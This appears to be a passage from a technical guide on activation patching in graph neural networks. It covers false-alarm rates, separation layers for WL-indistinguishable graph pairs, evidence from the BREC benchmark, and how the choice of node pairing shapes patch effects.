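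The real false-alarm rate seems to be below 5%. 3-WL can't distinguish 90 of the regular pairs in BREC, so a 5% rate should give PPGN four or five false separations among them, but the test found none. Wang and Zhang also accept a network's results only if all 400 pairs pass the reliability check, but at a 5% rate, about 20 would fail by chance. Rounding errors probably don't follow the normal distribution that the test assumes. An experimenter should measure the false-alarm rate on isomorphic copies instead of relying on the nominal 5%.

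### Extending the test to patch effects

The published test compares unpatched outputs, and no one appears to have applied it to patch effects. The extension is simple, because a patch effect is already a difference between two outputs. For each site (one node at one layer), the experimenter does the following:

1. Renumber both graphs at random and shuffle their lists of edges.
2. Carry the matching along, so that each node keeps the same partner under its new number.
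3. Patch the same node as before, under its new number, and record the effect.
4. Repeat this 32 times and compute $T^2$ from the effects.
5. Do the same with an isomorphic copy of the receiving graph as donor.

Shuffling the edges matters because renumbering alone may leave the order of the additions unchanged. Franco, Moura and colleagues (2026) take similar precautions when they test numerical summaries of graphs on BREC in *Message-passing graph persistence*. They compute in double precision and change the node numbers, the node order, and the order and direction of the edges. They count a pair as separated only if the two graphs' summaries differ by more than 0.000001 and each graph's summary stays the same under three such changes.

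If the network has a single output number, the statistic becomes the square of an ordinary $t$-statistic:

$$T^2 = \frac{q\,\bar{e}^{\,2}}{s^2}$$

Here $\bar{e}$ is the mean effect and $s$ its standard deviation over the renumberings. With 32 renumberings, the 5% threshold is 4.16. An output with $d$ numbers requires more than $d$ renumberings, because otherwise $S$ has no inverse.

The formula also fails if all 32 effects are equal, since $s$ is then zero. This is common in networks that compute with whole numbers. The site passes if all the effects are zero, but any other shared value, such as −4, means the code has a fault, even if the computer reports an undefined value.

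A high $T^2$ can come from rounding error rather than a fault. The two graphs have different edges, so their rounding errors may average out to slightly different values, and with enough renumberings the test will detect even a tiny bias. The experimenter should therefore also check whether the effect is larger than the effects measured on isomorphic copies, and whether it persists in double precision.

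### Testing many sites

A six-layer network run on a ten-node graph has 60 sites. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, three sites should fail by chance even if the code is correct. If the sites were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 95%.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of sites, which leaves 0.083% for each. With 32 renumberings and a single output, this raises the threshold for $T^2$ from 4.16 to about 13.7. The correction works even when the sites are not independent, but it relies on the extreme tail of the distribution, where the assumption of normal errors is least safe.

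Comparing the pair directly with isomorphic copies avoids this assumption. Wang and Zhang propose such a method for unpatched outputs. They run the reliability check $p$ times on each of the two graphs and use the largest of the $2p$ results as the threshold. They state that the chance of a false positive is $1/2^{2p}$, because the test result has a 1/2 chance of exceeding each of those $2p$ results.

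This bound is wrong. Multiplying the chances would require independent comparisons, but all of them involve the same test result, and a result that exceeds one of the others is more likely to exceed the rest as well. If all $2p + 1$ results come from the same distribution and every ranking is equally likely, each has the same chance of being the largest. The correct chance is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2p+1}$$

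With $p = 1$ this is 1/3 instead of 1/4. With $p = 5$ it is 1/11, or about 9%, whereas the stated bound is about 0.1%. This does not affect the published BREC results, because Wang and Zhang used the fixed threshold of 72.34 for them.

With the correct formula, a single test can cover all sites. The experimenter patches each of the 60 sites in turn and records the largest absolute effect, once for the indistinguishable pair and 19 times for isomorphic copies, with the nodes renumbered each time. If rounding alone causes the effects and the noise is similar in both cases, the pair has a 1 in 20 chance of giving the largest of the 20 values, so the false-alarm rate for the whole set of sites is 5%, however strongly their errors are correlated.

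### A positive control by hand

Moving edge 6-1 of the six-node ring to 1-3 gives a triangle on nodes 1, 2 and 3 with a tail from node 3 through nodes 4 and 5 to node 6. This is the same graph, apart from the numbering, that swapping a single edge produced earlier. 1-WL separates it from the ring, so no colour-preserving matching exists, but the experimenter can pair the nodes by number.

After one layer of the toy network, the states are 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 in the ring and 3, 3, 4, 3, 3, 2 in the new graph. After two layers the outputs are 54 and 56. Correct code should give the following results when the patch comes after the first layer or replaces the edges in the second:

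| What comes from the donor | Output when the ring is the receiving graph | Output when the new graph is the receiving graph |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 | 56 |
| State of node 3 | 57 | 52 |
| State of node 6 | 51 | 58 |
| All states | 54 | 54 |
| Edges | 54 | 54 |
| All states and edges | 56 | 54 |

With the ring as the receiving graph, patching node 3 has an effect of +3, because its state increases by 1 and enters the output three times, once through itself and once through each of its two neighbours. Patching node 6 has an effect of −3, because its state decreases by 1 and also enters the output three times. The two effects cancel when all states come from the donor.

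Replacing only the edges has no effect either. But replacing both states and edges gives 56. To see why, we can write the output as a sum over the first-layer states $h_v$, where $n_v$ is the number of neighbours of node $v$ in the second layer:

$$\text{output} = \sum_v h_v\,(1 + n_v)$$

Changing both factors adds the product of the two changes at each node. At node 3, the state and the number of neighbours both increase by 1, so the product is 1. At node 6, both decrease by 1, so the product is also 1. These two products account for the difference of 2.

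An experimenter who patched only from the new graph into the ring might conclude from the zeros that neither the states nor the edges matter. In the other direction, replacing either one lowers the output from 56 to 54. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this situation for components that only work together, where the direction of patching determines whether patching reveals their effect. This is a good reason to run the positive control in both directions.

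Patching results for a trained network can't be worked out by hand, except in one row of the table, where the result is known for any weights. If all states at some layer come from the donor and the later layers use the donor's edges, the output must equal the donor's output up to rounding. The pair's outputs should also differ by far more than the noise floor, since otherwise even correct patches would be hard to detect.

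### Finding the cause of an unexpected reading

The quickest way to locate a fault is to change one thing at a time, first running the same graph twice, then changing the batch, then renumbering the graph, and finally comparing the two graphs. Comparing internal states is more informative than comparing outputs, because differences between states can cancel in the readout.

| Reading | Likely cause | Next step |
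|---|---|---|
| Two runs on the same graph differ by more than rounding | Random features, random sampling or dropout | Turn off the source of randomness |
| A graph's states depend on which other graphs are in the batch | Batch statistics | Switch normalisation to evaluation mode |
| A node's state changes when the graph is renumbered | Leaked node identifiers | Compare the input features of partner nodes |
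| The same, but only with eigenvector features | Arbitrary signs or bases | Set these features to zero and repeat |
| States change when only the edge list is shuffled | A step that depends on order | Look for ties that the code breaks by position |
| States pass these checks, but patches have an effect on pairs with several colours and none on regular pairs | Wrong pairing | Compare the colours of partner nodes |
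| Patches have an effect even on a regular pair, although partners have equal states | Activations from the wrong layer | Compare the layer numbers of the saved and replaced states |
| All effects are zero, even on the positive control | The code never applies the patch | Write a very large number into a state and check the output |

Fixing the random seed makes the readings repeatable but doesn't solve the problem of random features. Each node number then always receives the same random value, which acts as a node identifier.

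False separations caused by eigenvector features can be mistaken for rounding errors. In *Enhancing GNNs with Architecture-Agnostic Graph Transformations*, Li, Großmann and Wolf (2024) added isomorphic pairs to two datasets as a check, 600 to EXP and 400 to BREC. A plain GIN separated none of them. With Laplacian eigenvectors as extra features, it wrongly separated 26 in EXP and 30 in BREC. Li and colleagues attribute this to discrepancies in the network's computation, which they observed in two software libraries even after rounding the inputs.

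The choice of eigenvectors is another possible cause. Their signs are arbitrary, and when an eigenvalue is repeated, software can choose among infinitely many sets of eigenvectors. The six-node ring has the eigenvalues 0, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 4, so four of its six eigenvectors belong to repeated eigenvalues. Two isomorphic copies can therefore receive very different features, and rounding the inputs won't make them equal. This explanation fits the results better, because GIN made no such errors with any of the other eight kinds of preprocessing that Li and colleagues tried.

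Ties are an easily overlooked reason that results can depend on order. Franco and colleagues used a faster version of an existing method that processes only every third event in a sorted list. When several events have the same value, their order in the list can affect which ones the method processes, so renumbering the graph may change the result. Indistinguishable pairs are especially prone to this because they often contain many nodes with equal states. Rounding can also decide a tie, in which case a tiny error has a large effect that doesn't shrink in double precision.

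Patches between the two graphs sometimes have a clear effect in double precision even though isomorphic copies pass every check and the matching is correct. The network may then have information that 1-WL lacks, such as triangle counts. If so, the effect is real and the pair is no longer a negative control for that network, but the first layer where matched nodes' states differ shows where the information enters.

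## Finding the layer at which a more expressive network separates the graphs

A network more expressive than 1-WL may compute equal states for the two graphs of an indistinguishable pair in its early layers and different states in later ones. Patches can have real effects only once the states differ, so the experimenter needs to find the separation layer, the first layer at which no one-to-one matching of nodes makes the states of the two graphs equal. If the network stores states for pairs of nodes, the definition applies to matchings of those states.

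### Measuring the separation

This measurement needs only the two unpatched runs. For each layer $\ell$, the experimenter computes the smallest average difference that any pairing $\pi$ of the $n$ nodes can achieve:

$$D_\ell = \min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v} \big\lVert h_v^{(\ell)} - h_{\pi(v)}^{(\ell)} \big\rVert$$

$D_\ell$ is zero exactly when both graphs have the same multiset of states. If each state is a single number, sorting both lists and pairing them in order gives the minimum. For vector states, a standard assignment-problem solver finds the minimum in time roughly proportional to $n^3$, which is fast enough even for the 256 pair states of a 16-node graph.

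As with patch effects, isomorphic copies give the noise floor, which has to be measured separately at each layer. With 119 copies, rounding alone has a 1 in 120 chance of giving the real pair the largest distance at a given layer. The chance of a false separation anywhere in a six-layer network is then at most 5%.

It is best to record $D_\ell$ for every layer, because a separation can disappear in a later layer. Dividing $D_\ell$ by the average size of the states makes the layers easier to compare.

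### Information in the input

The six-node ring and the two triangles show how the separation layer depends on the architecture. Some networks receive features that already distinguish the graphs, so they separate them at layer 0:

- The number of triangles at each node is 0 in the ring and 1 in the triangles.
- The eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix are 2, 1, 1, −1, −1, −2 for the ring and 2, 2, −1, −1, −1, −1 for the triangles.
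- The three-step return probability of a random walk is 0 in the ring and 1/4 in the triangles.

In *Plain Transformers Can be Powerful Graph Learners*, Ma, Pal and colleagues (2025) add each node's random-walk return probabilities to its state before the transformer's first layer. They also use the probabilities of walking from one node to another to adjust the attention between those nodes. If the probabilities cover three steps, the separation layer is 0.

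If the random-walk probabilities cover only two steps, every node has the same return probabilities. The probabilities of moving between nodes still differ between the two graphs, because a two-step walk can end at a neighbour of its starting node in the triangles but not in the ring. Ordinary attention weights cannot separate the graphs in the first layer, because they add up to 1 and a weighted average of equal states is the same whatever the weights. Ma and colleagues include an optional factor that multiplies each weight after normalisation. The total weight in the first layer can then differ between the graphs, so the separation layer is 1.

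Edge features also take one layer to reach the node states. Flora and colleagues tested effective resistance, the electrical resistance between two nodes if every edge were a one-ohm resistor. An edge of the ring is in parallel with a path of five other edges, so its effective resistance is 5/6 ohm, while an edge of a triangle is in parallel with a path of two, so its effective resistance is 2/3 ohm. If the toy network multiplies each message by the resistance of its edge, the states after one layer are 8/3 in the ring and 7/3 in the triangles.

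Normalisation could then remove this separation. Ma and colleagues point out that two common methods, layer normalisation and root-mean-square normalisation, discard the overall size of a state. Root-mean-square normalisation divides each state by its size, so 8/3 and 7/3 both become 1.

Closely related encodings can have very different separation layers. Flora and colleagues also prove that the biharmonic distance, a variant of effective resistance, can separate some pairs of trees in one layer, while effective resistance needs a number of layers proportional to the size of the trees. Every edge of a tree has resistance 1, so resistance adds no information there, whereas the biharmonic distance depends on how many nodes lie on each side of the edge. 1-WL can eventually separate these trees, so they are suitable as positive controls but not negative ones.

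The ring and the triangles can also make a weak encoding look strong, because only one of the two graphs is connected. Flora and colleagues tested encodings based on the smallest eigenvalues of the Laplacian. In a connected graph with $n$ nodes, the encoding for the smallest eigenvalue is $1/n$ for every pair of nodes. It is 1/6 for every pair in the ring, but 1/3 within a triangle and 0 between the triangles. This encoding separates the two graphs, but in Flora and colleagues' experiments it separated none of the 300 BREC pairs outside the Cai-Fürer-Immerman category. The triangular prism and $K_{3,3}$ would have been a better test because both are connected.

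### Pair states and marked nodes

A pair network such as PPGN keeps its states in a matrix, and its layers multiply these matrices. If the input is the adjacency matrix $A$, the first product can be $A^2$, which counts the two-step walks between nodes. In both graphs, $A^2$ has six entries of 2, twelve of 1 and eighteen of 0, so the product alone does not separate the graphs. But the 1s correspond to pairs of nodes two steps apart in the ring and to pairs of neighbours in the triangles, so a layer that keeps $A$ alongside $A^2$ separates the graphs at the first matrix product. The experimenter should compare the layer's whole output, not just the product.

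Node marking takes longer. The network runs on the graph with one node marked and usually repeats this for every node. Suppose that node 1 starts with state 1 and all others with 0. The toy network then gives these states:

| Layer | Ring, nodes 1 to 6 | Triangles, nodes 1 to 6 | $D_\ell$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
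| 2 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 | 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 7, 6, 3, 2, 3, 6 | 9, 9, 9, 0, 0, 0 | 2.67 |

After one layer, the marked node and its two neighbours have state 1 in both graphs. The neighbours exchange messages only in the second layer, and only if they share an edge, so the separation layer is 2. Pairing nodes by number would wrongly suggest layer 1, because the states of nodes 3 and 6 each differ between the two graphs at that layer. By symmetry, marking any other node gives the same lists in a different order.

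The separation layer also depends on which states the network keeps. The marked node's state is 3 in both graphs after two layers, but after three layers it is 7 in one graph and 9 in the other. A network that keeps only the marked node's state therefore separates the graphs one layer later.

Each layer of the toy network multiplies the states by $A + I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so marking a node and running two layers produces states that are also a row of $(A + I)^2$. A pair network can compute the whole matrix in a single product.

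Larger rings let the experimenter choose the separation layer in advance. One ring of $2k$ nodes and two rings of $k$ nodes are indistinguishable for every $k \geq 3$. With one marked node, the graphs cannot separate until messages travelling in opposite directions meet on the far side of the smaller ring, which takes $k/2$ layers, rounded up. Two rings of 20 nodes and one of 40 therefore separate at layer 10. A pair network needs only four matrix products to separate them, because each product doubles the distance it covers. The experimenter can check the code that measures $D_\ell$ against these known answers.

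Some networks extract each node's neighbourhood and pass messages only within it. Node 1 and its neighbours form a path in the ring and a triangle in the other graph. After one layer of the toy network, their states are 3, 2, 2 in the path and 3, 3, 3 in the triangle, so the first layer of message passing within the neighbourhoods separates the graphs.

### Graphs that most of these methods cannot separate

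The 4×4 rook graph and the Shrikhande graph defeat all the methods described so far. Both graphs satisfy

$$A^2 = 4I + 2J$$

where $J$ is the matrix of all ones. There are six two-step walks from each node back to itself and two to every other node, whether or not the two nodes share an edge. Any further product of $I$, $A$ and $J$ is again a combination of these three matrices. Pair states can therefore take only three values, which correspond to the three starting colours of 2-FWL and occur equally often in both graphs.

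The equation also determines the eigenvalues, which are 6 (once), 2 (six times) and −2 (nine times) in both graphs. Marking one node doesn't separate the graphs either. The marked node's 6 neighbours each have 2 neighbours among themselves and 3 among the 9 other nodes, and each of those 9 has 2 neighbours among the 6 and 4 among the 9. Since these numbers are the same in both graphs, message passing produces the same output for both.

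Marking two adjacent nodes does separate the graphs. The marked nodes have two common neighbours, which share an edge in the rook graph but not in the Shrikhande graph. If both marked nodes start with 1 and the others with 0, each common neighbour has state 2 after one layer. The neighbours of each common neighbour then have states 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 in the rook graph and 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 in the Shrikhande graph. The toy network cannot use this difference, because both lists add to 6. A network that adds the squares of the neighbours' states gets 12 and 10, so its separation layer is 2.

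Yang's test, which stores a state for every ordered pair of edges, separates the two graphs in its first update. For two edges that share no node, it counts the edges that touch both. The count is four only if the endpoints form a four-clique. Each four-clique contains six ordered pairs of such edges, so the rook graph's eight four-cliques give 48 pairs with a count of four. The Shrikhande graph has no four-cliques, so it has no such pairs. The disadvantage is that the test stores 2,304 states for a graph with 48 edges, compared with 256 for a test on ordered pairs of nodes.

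The table gives the earliest layer at which a network can separate the graphs if its only advantage over 1-WL is the one listed. A particular network may separate them later or not at all.

| What the network uses | Ring and triangles | Rook and Shrikhande graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle counts at nodes | Input | Never: 6 at every node |
| Adjacency eigenvalues | Input | Never |
| Three-step return probabilities | Input | Never: 1/18 at every node |
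| Effective resistance of edges | Layer 1 | Never: 5/16 on every edge |
| Messages within each node's neighbourhood | Layer 1 | Never |
| States of node pairs | First matrix product | Never |
| One marked node | Layer 2 | Never |
| Two adjacent marked nodes | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
| States of edge pairs | First update | First update |

### Readouts that hide the separation

With node 1 marked, the toy network's states after two layers add up to 9 for both the ring and the triangles, so summing them hides the difference between the graphs. More layers don't help, because each node passes its state to itself and two neighbours, which triples the total in both graphs at every layer. Squaring the states before adding them gives 19 for the ring and 27 for the triangles. A small trained network applied to each state before the sum could also separate the graphs.

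Talhi, Wolf and Monod (2026), in *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts*, prove that a linear readout that ignores node order depends only on the average of the node states. They propose a replacement that computes the graph's symmetries, uses them to split the node states into components called channels, and summarises each channel separately.

The experiments changed only the readout and kept the rest of the network's design the same. With random weights, the new readout separated 33 of 36 hard pairs, while standard readouts gave almost identical outputs. When five kinds of network were trained to tell the rook graph from the Shrikhande graph, accuracy was about 45% with standard readouts and 100% with the new one.

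If all nodes start with the same features, the four message-passing networks among the five give every node in both graphs the same state, so $D_\ell$ is zero at every layer. Talhi and colleagues conclude that the earlier layers had produced informative states and that the standard readouts had discarded the information, but in these four networks there was no difference to discard. The new readout creates the difference by computing the symmetries from the edges.

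For example, the readout produces channels of dimension 2, 2, 1 and 1 for the ring and 4, 1 and 1 for the triangles. Equal node states fall entirely into the channel for constant values. Talhi and colleagues sort the channels by dimension and then by two properties of the edges. The constant channel comes fourth for the ring but second or third for the triangles, so the outputs differ even though all node states are the same.

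Such a network separates the graphs only at the readout. Patching node states between matched nodes has no effect at any layer, although the unpatched outputs differ. An experimenter who saw only the outputs would wrongly look for the difference in the layers before the readout.

### Evidence from BREC

BREC's 400 pairs provide evidence about many architectures, but its scores describe the networks' outputs, not their internal states. If a four-layer network gives different outputs for the two graphs in a pair, and its readout does not access the edges separately, its states must have separated by layer 4. Results at different depths therefore put an upper limit on the layer at which the states separate.

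Wang and Zhang counted how many pairs 3-WL separates after each round:

| Rounds of 3-WL | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs separated | 193 | 209 | 217 | 264 | 270 |

Most pairs separate in the first round, and another 47 separate in the fourth. Many of those 47 are probably Cai-Fürer-Immerman pairs, in which the relevant parts of each graph lie far apart.

These rounds do not correspond exactly to layers of PPGN, because PPGN follows 2-FWL, an equivalent test that Yang notes does not match 3-WL round by round. For example, 3-WL starts with a different colour for triples of nodes that form a triangle, so it separates the ring from the triangles before its first round, whereas 2-FWL needs one round.

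Wang and Zhang also measured how far from each node a network needs information to separate the graphs. They labelled every node with the exact structure of the graph within a fixed number of steps and then ran ordinary message passing. One step was enough for 252 pairs, and three steps separated all 300 pairs outside the Cai-Fürer-Immerman category. Separating all 400 pairs required ten steps. A Cai-Fürer-Immerman pair or two large rings would therefore suit an experiment that needs the graphs to separate deep inside a network.

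With positional encodings, a single layer is often enough to separate a pair. Flora and colleagues trained message-passing networks of different depths with effective resistance on the edges. The networks separated 52% of the BREC pairs with one or two layers, 51.75% with three and 51.5% with four. With biharmonic distance instead, they separated between 51.25% and 52.5%. The encodings already contain most of the useful information, so one layer can make most of these separations, though a deeper network may still separate a pair at a later layer.

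Trained networks also separate fewer pairs than they could in theory. The next table compares Wang and Zhang's results for trained and untrained networks with the number of pairs a corresponding exact test separates.

| Network | Exact test | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN | 270 | 233 | 212 |
| DS-GNN | 243 | 222 | 80 |
| δ-k-LGNN | 267 | 216 | 58 |
| I²-GNN | 301 | 281 | 267 |
| KP-GNN | 291 | 275 | 253 |
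| GSN | 254 | 254 | 254 |
| Graphormer | 83 | 79 | 79 |

GSN, which receives subgraph counts as input, reaches its limit without training. DS-GNN and δ-k-LGNN, which must build up the difference through message passing, improve most with training. An untrained network that fails the output test may still have slightly different states for the two graphs. $D_\ell$ can show whether the difference never arises or is lost in later layers.

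I²-GNN had the highest score of the trained networks. It gives separate marks to a node and one of its neighbours, which is also enough to separate the rook and Shrikhande graphs. It separated 100 regular pairs, 50 more than 3-WL can.

Adding layers did not always improve Wang and Zhang's results, which were best with four layers for KC-SetGNN, five for PPGN and six for δ-k-LGNN. In theory, extra layers cannot reduce the number of pairs an architecture can separate, but in practice they can make node states more alike. If a deep network fails to separate a pair, $D_\ell$ may have been large in the middle layers and small at the end.

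These scores are probably higher than a patching study should expect. Wang and Zhang trained each network only to tell one pair apart and reported the best result from ten random seeds, whereas a network that predicts a property of molecules is not trained to tell pairs apart. The experimenter needs to measure the separation layer in the network under study, because a published score for the same architecture does not establish it.

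Yang's edge-based test separated 359 pairs, 78 more than I²-GNN, and an untrained network built on the test matched its result on every pair. Talhi and colleagues report 90.1% for their readout, but this is the average accuracy on renumbered graphs, where guessing gives 50%. If the readout scores 100% on the pairs it separates and 50% on the others, 90.1% corresponds to about 320 separated pairs. Both methods compute additional structure from the edges, so neither result shows that ordinary message passing can separate these pairs.

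### Random features and identifiers

If every node starts with a random number, two runs on the same graph have different states from the start. $D_\ell$ is then positive at every layer even for isomorphic copies. A layer therefore separates the graphs only if the distribution of its states over many runs differs between them.

In the toy network, suppose each node starts with a state drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. After one layer, the three nodes of each triangle have the same state, which is the sum of their three starting values. The six states in the ring are almost certainly all different. The distributions therefore separate at layer 1, and a readout that counted distinct states could tell the graphs apart in one run.

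Adding the squares of the states is much less reliable. After one layer, this output averages 18 for both graphs. After two layers, it averages 114 for the ring and 162 for the triangles. These are six times the values of 19 and 27 from the run with one marked node, because each of the six starting values contributes as much on average as the single mark. The standard deviations across runs are 119 and 162, so the difference between the averages reaches three times its standard error only after about 160 runs on each graph.

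Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, call the difference between the expected outputs the population gap. They give a number of runs that is enough to detect a gap of at least $\Delta$ with an error probability of at most $\alpha$:

$$s > \frac{8L^2 K^2}{\Delta^2}\,\log\frac{2}{\alpha}$$

Here $K$ is the largest possible distance between two starting states, and moving every starting state by at most some distance changes the network's output by at most $L$ times that distance. The formula doesn't apply to the squared output above, because no such $L$ exists for it. If $LK = 1$, detecting a gap of 0.1 with a 5% error rate takes about 2,950 runs, and halving the gap quadruples that number.

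For some pairs, the number of runs needed to tell the graphs apart grows exponentially with their size. Nerem and colleagues build such pairs by combining many copies of the six-node ring and the two triangles through Cai-Fürer-Immerman gadgets, so that a run that fails to distinguish even one ring from its matching triangles also fails to distinguish the whole graphs. With two random colours, all six nodes of a ring receive the same colour with probability 1/32, and so do all six nodes of the two triangles. Both happen together for a given copy in about one run in 1,000, so in a large graph they almost certainly happen for at least one copy.

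DropGNN deletes nodes at random, and it separates more BREC pairs when it takes more samples. Wang and Zhang report that it separated 177 pairs with 100 samples, 222 with 200 and 260 with 1,200. The last result exceeds the theoretical limit they give, 251, which is based on marking one node at a time. Deleting several nodes at once probably provides more information than marking one.

A network can also learn to ignore random identifiers. Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utilization of Unique Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks*, trained networks to decide whether a node belongs to a triangle. A network with constant inputs reached 75.4% accuracy, and one with new random identifiers in every run reached 74.9%. When they redrew a node's identifier 10,000 times, the second network's prediction almost never changed. The network could in principle have used the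 identifiers to detect triangles, but it did not learn to do so in training.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues then added a penalty for differences between the final states of two runs with different identifiers, which raised accuracy to 88.5%. They prove that a message-passing network gains nothing from identifiers if every layer has to give the same result whatever the identifiers are. A three-layer network in which only the last layer has to meet this condition can exceed 1-WL. In such a network, the experimenter has to compare distributions in the hidden layers but can compare single runs at the last layer. Redrawing the identifiers on the same graph will show whether the last layer ignores them. This check should include the graphs used for patching, because they also prove that a network can ignore identifiers on some graphs but not on others.

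## Patching after the graphs have separated

Comparing states layer by layer shows where the two graphs first differ inside a network, but not whether the output depends on that difference, which patching can test. From the separation layer onwards, however, every pairing of nodes includes at least one pair whose states differ, so the patch effects depend partly on which nodes the experimenter has paired.

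The six-node ring and the two triangles, with node 1 marked in each, are small enough to work through by hand. After two layers of the toy network, a readout that sums the squared node states gives 19 for the ring and 27 for the triangles, so the patches have to account for a difference of 8.

### Same total, different nodes

The table shows how patching one node after layer 2 affects the ring's output under two ways of pairing the nodes. In the number pairing, the donor's triangles are 1-2-3 and 4-5-6. The neighbour pairing renumbers the donor so that its triangles are 1-2-6 and 3-4-5, which gives the marked node the same two neighbours, 2 and 6, in both graphs.

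| Node | State in the ring | Donor state, number pairing | Effect | Donor state, neighbour pairing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | +5 | 3 | +5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | +8 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | −4 | 3 | +5 |
| Sum | | | 8 | | 8 |

Every other pairing also gives a sum of 8. If the readout applies a function $g$ to each state and adds the results, patching node $v$ after the last layer changes the output by $g(h_{\pi(v)}) - g(h_v)$. These changes sum over all nodes to the donor's output minus the receiving graph's output, whatever the pairing $\pi$. The pairing affects only how this total is divided among the nodes.

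Under the number pairing, patching node 3 alone raises the output from 19 to 27, a normalised effect of exactly 1. The effect is 1 only because 9 − 1 happens to equal 8, but a researcher could easily conclude from it that node 3 accounts for the whole difference. Under the neighbour pairing, the same node has a normalised effect of −1/8.

Heimersheim and Nanda give another reason for caution when patching a single late component restores an output. In their made-up circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", patching one late neuron is enough because its donor value already reflects everything earlier components did in the donor run. A donor state from layer 2 likewise reflects the donor's edges in both layers, so patching it cannot show which layer's edges matter.

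### False effects before the separation layer

At layer 1 the graphs have not separated, but the number pairing still produces large effects. Patching node 3 changes its state from 0 to 1 and raises the ring's output from 19 to 28, while patching node 6 changes its state from 1 to 0 and lowers the output from 19 to 10. Both changes are larger than the difference between the two graphs' outputs. Each patch also creates a combination of states that neither graph produces, since both graphs have three nodes in state 1 and the ring has four after the first patch and two after the second. With the neighbour pairing, no patch at this layer changes the output.

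Replacing all six states under the number pairing leaves the output at 19. The next layer gives 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, which are the ring's usual states shifted by one node, as if node 2 were marked.

Measures that compare internal states can also mislead if the pairing is poor. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, a patching study of protein-folding models, calculate how far a patch moves later states towards the donor's:

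$$\alpha = \frac{\langle h_{\text{patched}} - h_{\text{receiving}},\ h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{receiving}} \rangle}{\lVert h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{receiving}} \rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means the states stayed as they were in the receiving run, and 1 means they now equal the donor's. The six shifted states are still the ring's own states in a different order, but the number pairing gives them a value of 6/10, as if the patch had moved them most of the way to the donor.

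### Swapping the edges of one layer

A structure swap can test whether the difference comes from the edges. The next table gives the output for each combination of states entering layer 2 and edges used in that layer.

| States entering layer 2 | Edges in layer 2 | Output, number pairing | Output, neighbour pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Ring | 19 | 19 |
| Triangles | Ring | 19 | 19 |
| Ring | Triangles | 15 | 27 |
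| Triangles | Triangles | 27 | 27 |

Under the number pairing, the ring's three nodes with state 1 fall into different triangles, so the triangles' edges seem to lower the ring's output by 4, and the output reaches 27 only if the states change as well. Under the neighbour pairing, the three nodes fall into the same triangle, and the edges alone produce the full difference. Using the triangles' edges only in layer 1 has no effect under either pairing, so the difference enters through the edges used in layer 2.

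The neighbour pairing keeps the layer-1 states equal, so the full swap must reproduce the donor's output for any weights. This makes it a check on the code. Showing how the network produces the difference requires smaller swaps.

Under the neighbour pairing, the triangles have edges 2-6 and 3-5 where the ring has 2-3 and 5-6. Changing these edges one at a time in layer 2 has the following effects:

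- Adding 2-6 raises the output by 10, because the marked node's two neighbours now exchange messages.
- Removing 2-3 lowers it by 1, and so does removing 5-6.
- Adding 3-5 has no effect, since both nodes have state 0 after layer 1.

These effects add up to 8. But like the Cai-Fürer-Immerman twist, they don't single out particular edges of the ring, because each ring edge is removed twice over all six marks.

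With a third layer, the outputs are 143 for the ring and 243 for the triangles, and the effects of the edges are no longer additive. All values in the next table use the neighbour pairing.

| Layers that use the triangles' edges | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 143 | 0 |
| 1 | 143 | 0 |
| 2 | 171 | +28 |
| 3 | 159 | +16 |
| 2 and 3 | 243 | +100 |

The graphs separate at layer 2, but more than half of the final difference appears only when layers 2 and 3 both use the triangles' edges. Language models can show similar interactions. Zhang and Nanda patched groups of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and found peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sums of the single-layer effects. Researchers should therefore swap layers both singly and together, rather than assume that only the separation layer matters.

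### Choosing and averaging pairings

The neighbour pairing works better because it keeps the states of paired nodes equal until the graphs separate. The experimenter can find such pairings as follows:

1. Find the separation layer from the two unpatched runs.
2. Put two nodes in the same group if their states are equal, up to rounding, at every earlier layer.
3. Check that each group has as many nodes in one graph as in the other, and pair nodes only within groups.
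4. If the groups don't match, form them again from the states at the last layer before separation. A structure swap at the separation layer needs only these to be equal.
5. Patch under all the permitted pairings and report the average effect of each node, the range and the total.

In the marked example, the groups are the marked node, its two neighbours and the other three nodes, which leaves $1! \times 2! \times 3! = 12$ pairings. All 12 put the donor's edges in the same places and give the same effects as the neighbour pairing, so averaging over them loses no information. In less symmetrical graphs, the effects can differ between pairings, and the range shows by how much.

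Averaging over too many pairings can produce a misleading result. If the only requirement is that the marked nodes are partners, there are 120 pairings, and each unmarked node receives a 3 in two-fifths of them and a 0 in the rest. The average effects after layer 2 are −0.4 for nodes 2 and 6, +2.6 for nodes 3 and 5, and +3.6 for node 4. They still add up to 8, but node 4 now has the largest effect, though it has none under any of the 12 better pairings.

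A single-node patch needs only one run for each possible partner of the patched node, because the rest of the pairing doesn't affect the result. If no node is marked, decalin and bicyclopentyl each have groups of 2, 4 and 4 nodes before separation, so one layer requires 4 + 16 + 16 = 36 patched runs, although there are 1,152 pairings. Structure swaps and patches on several nodes depend on more of the pairing, so a random sample of pairings is more practical for them.

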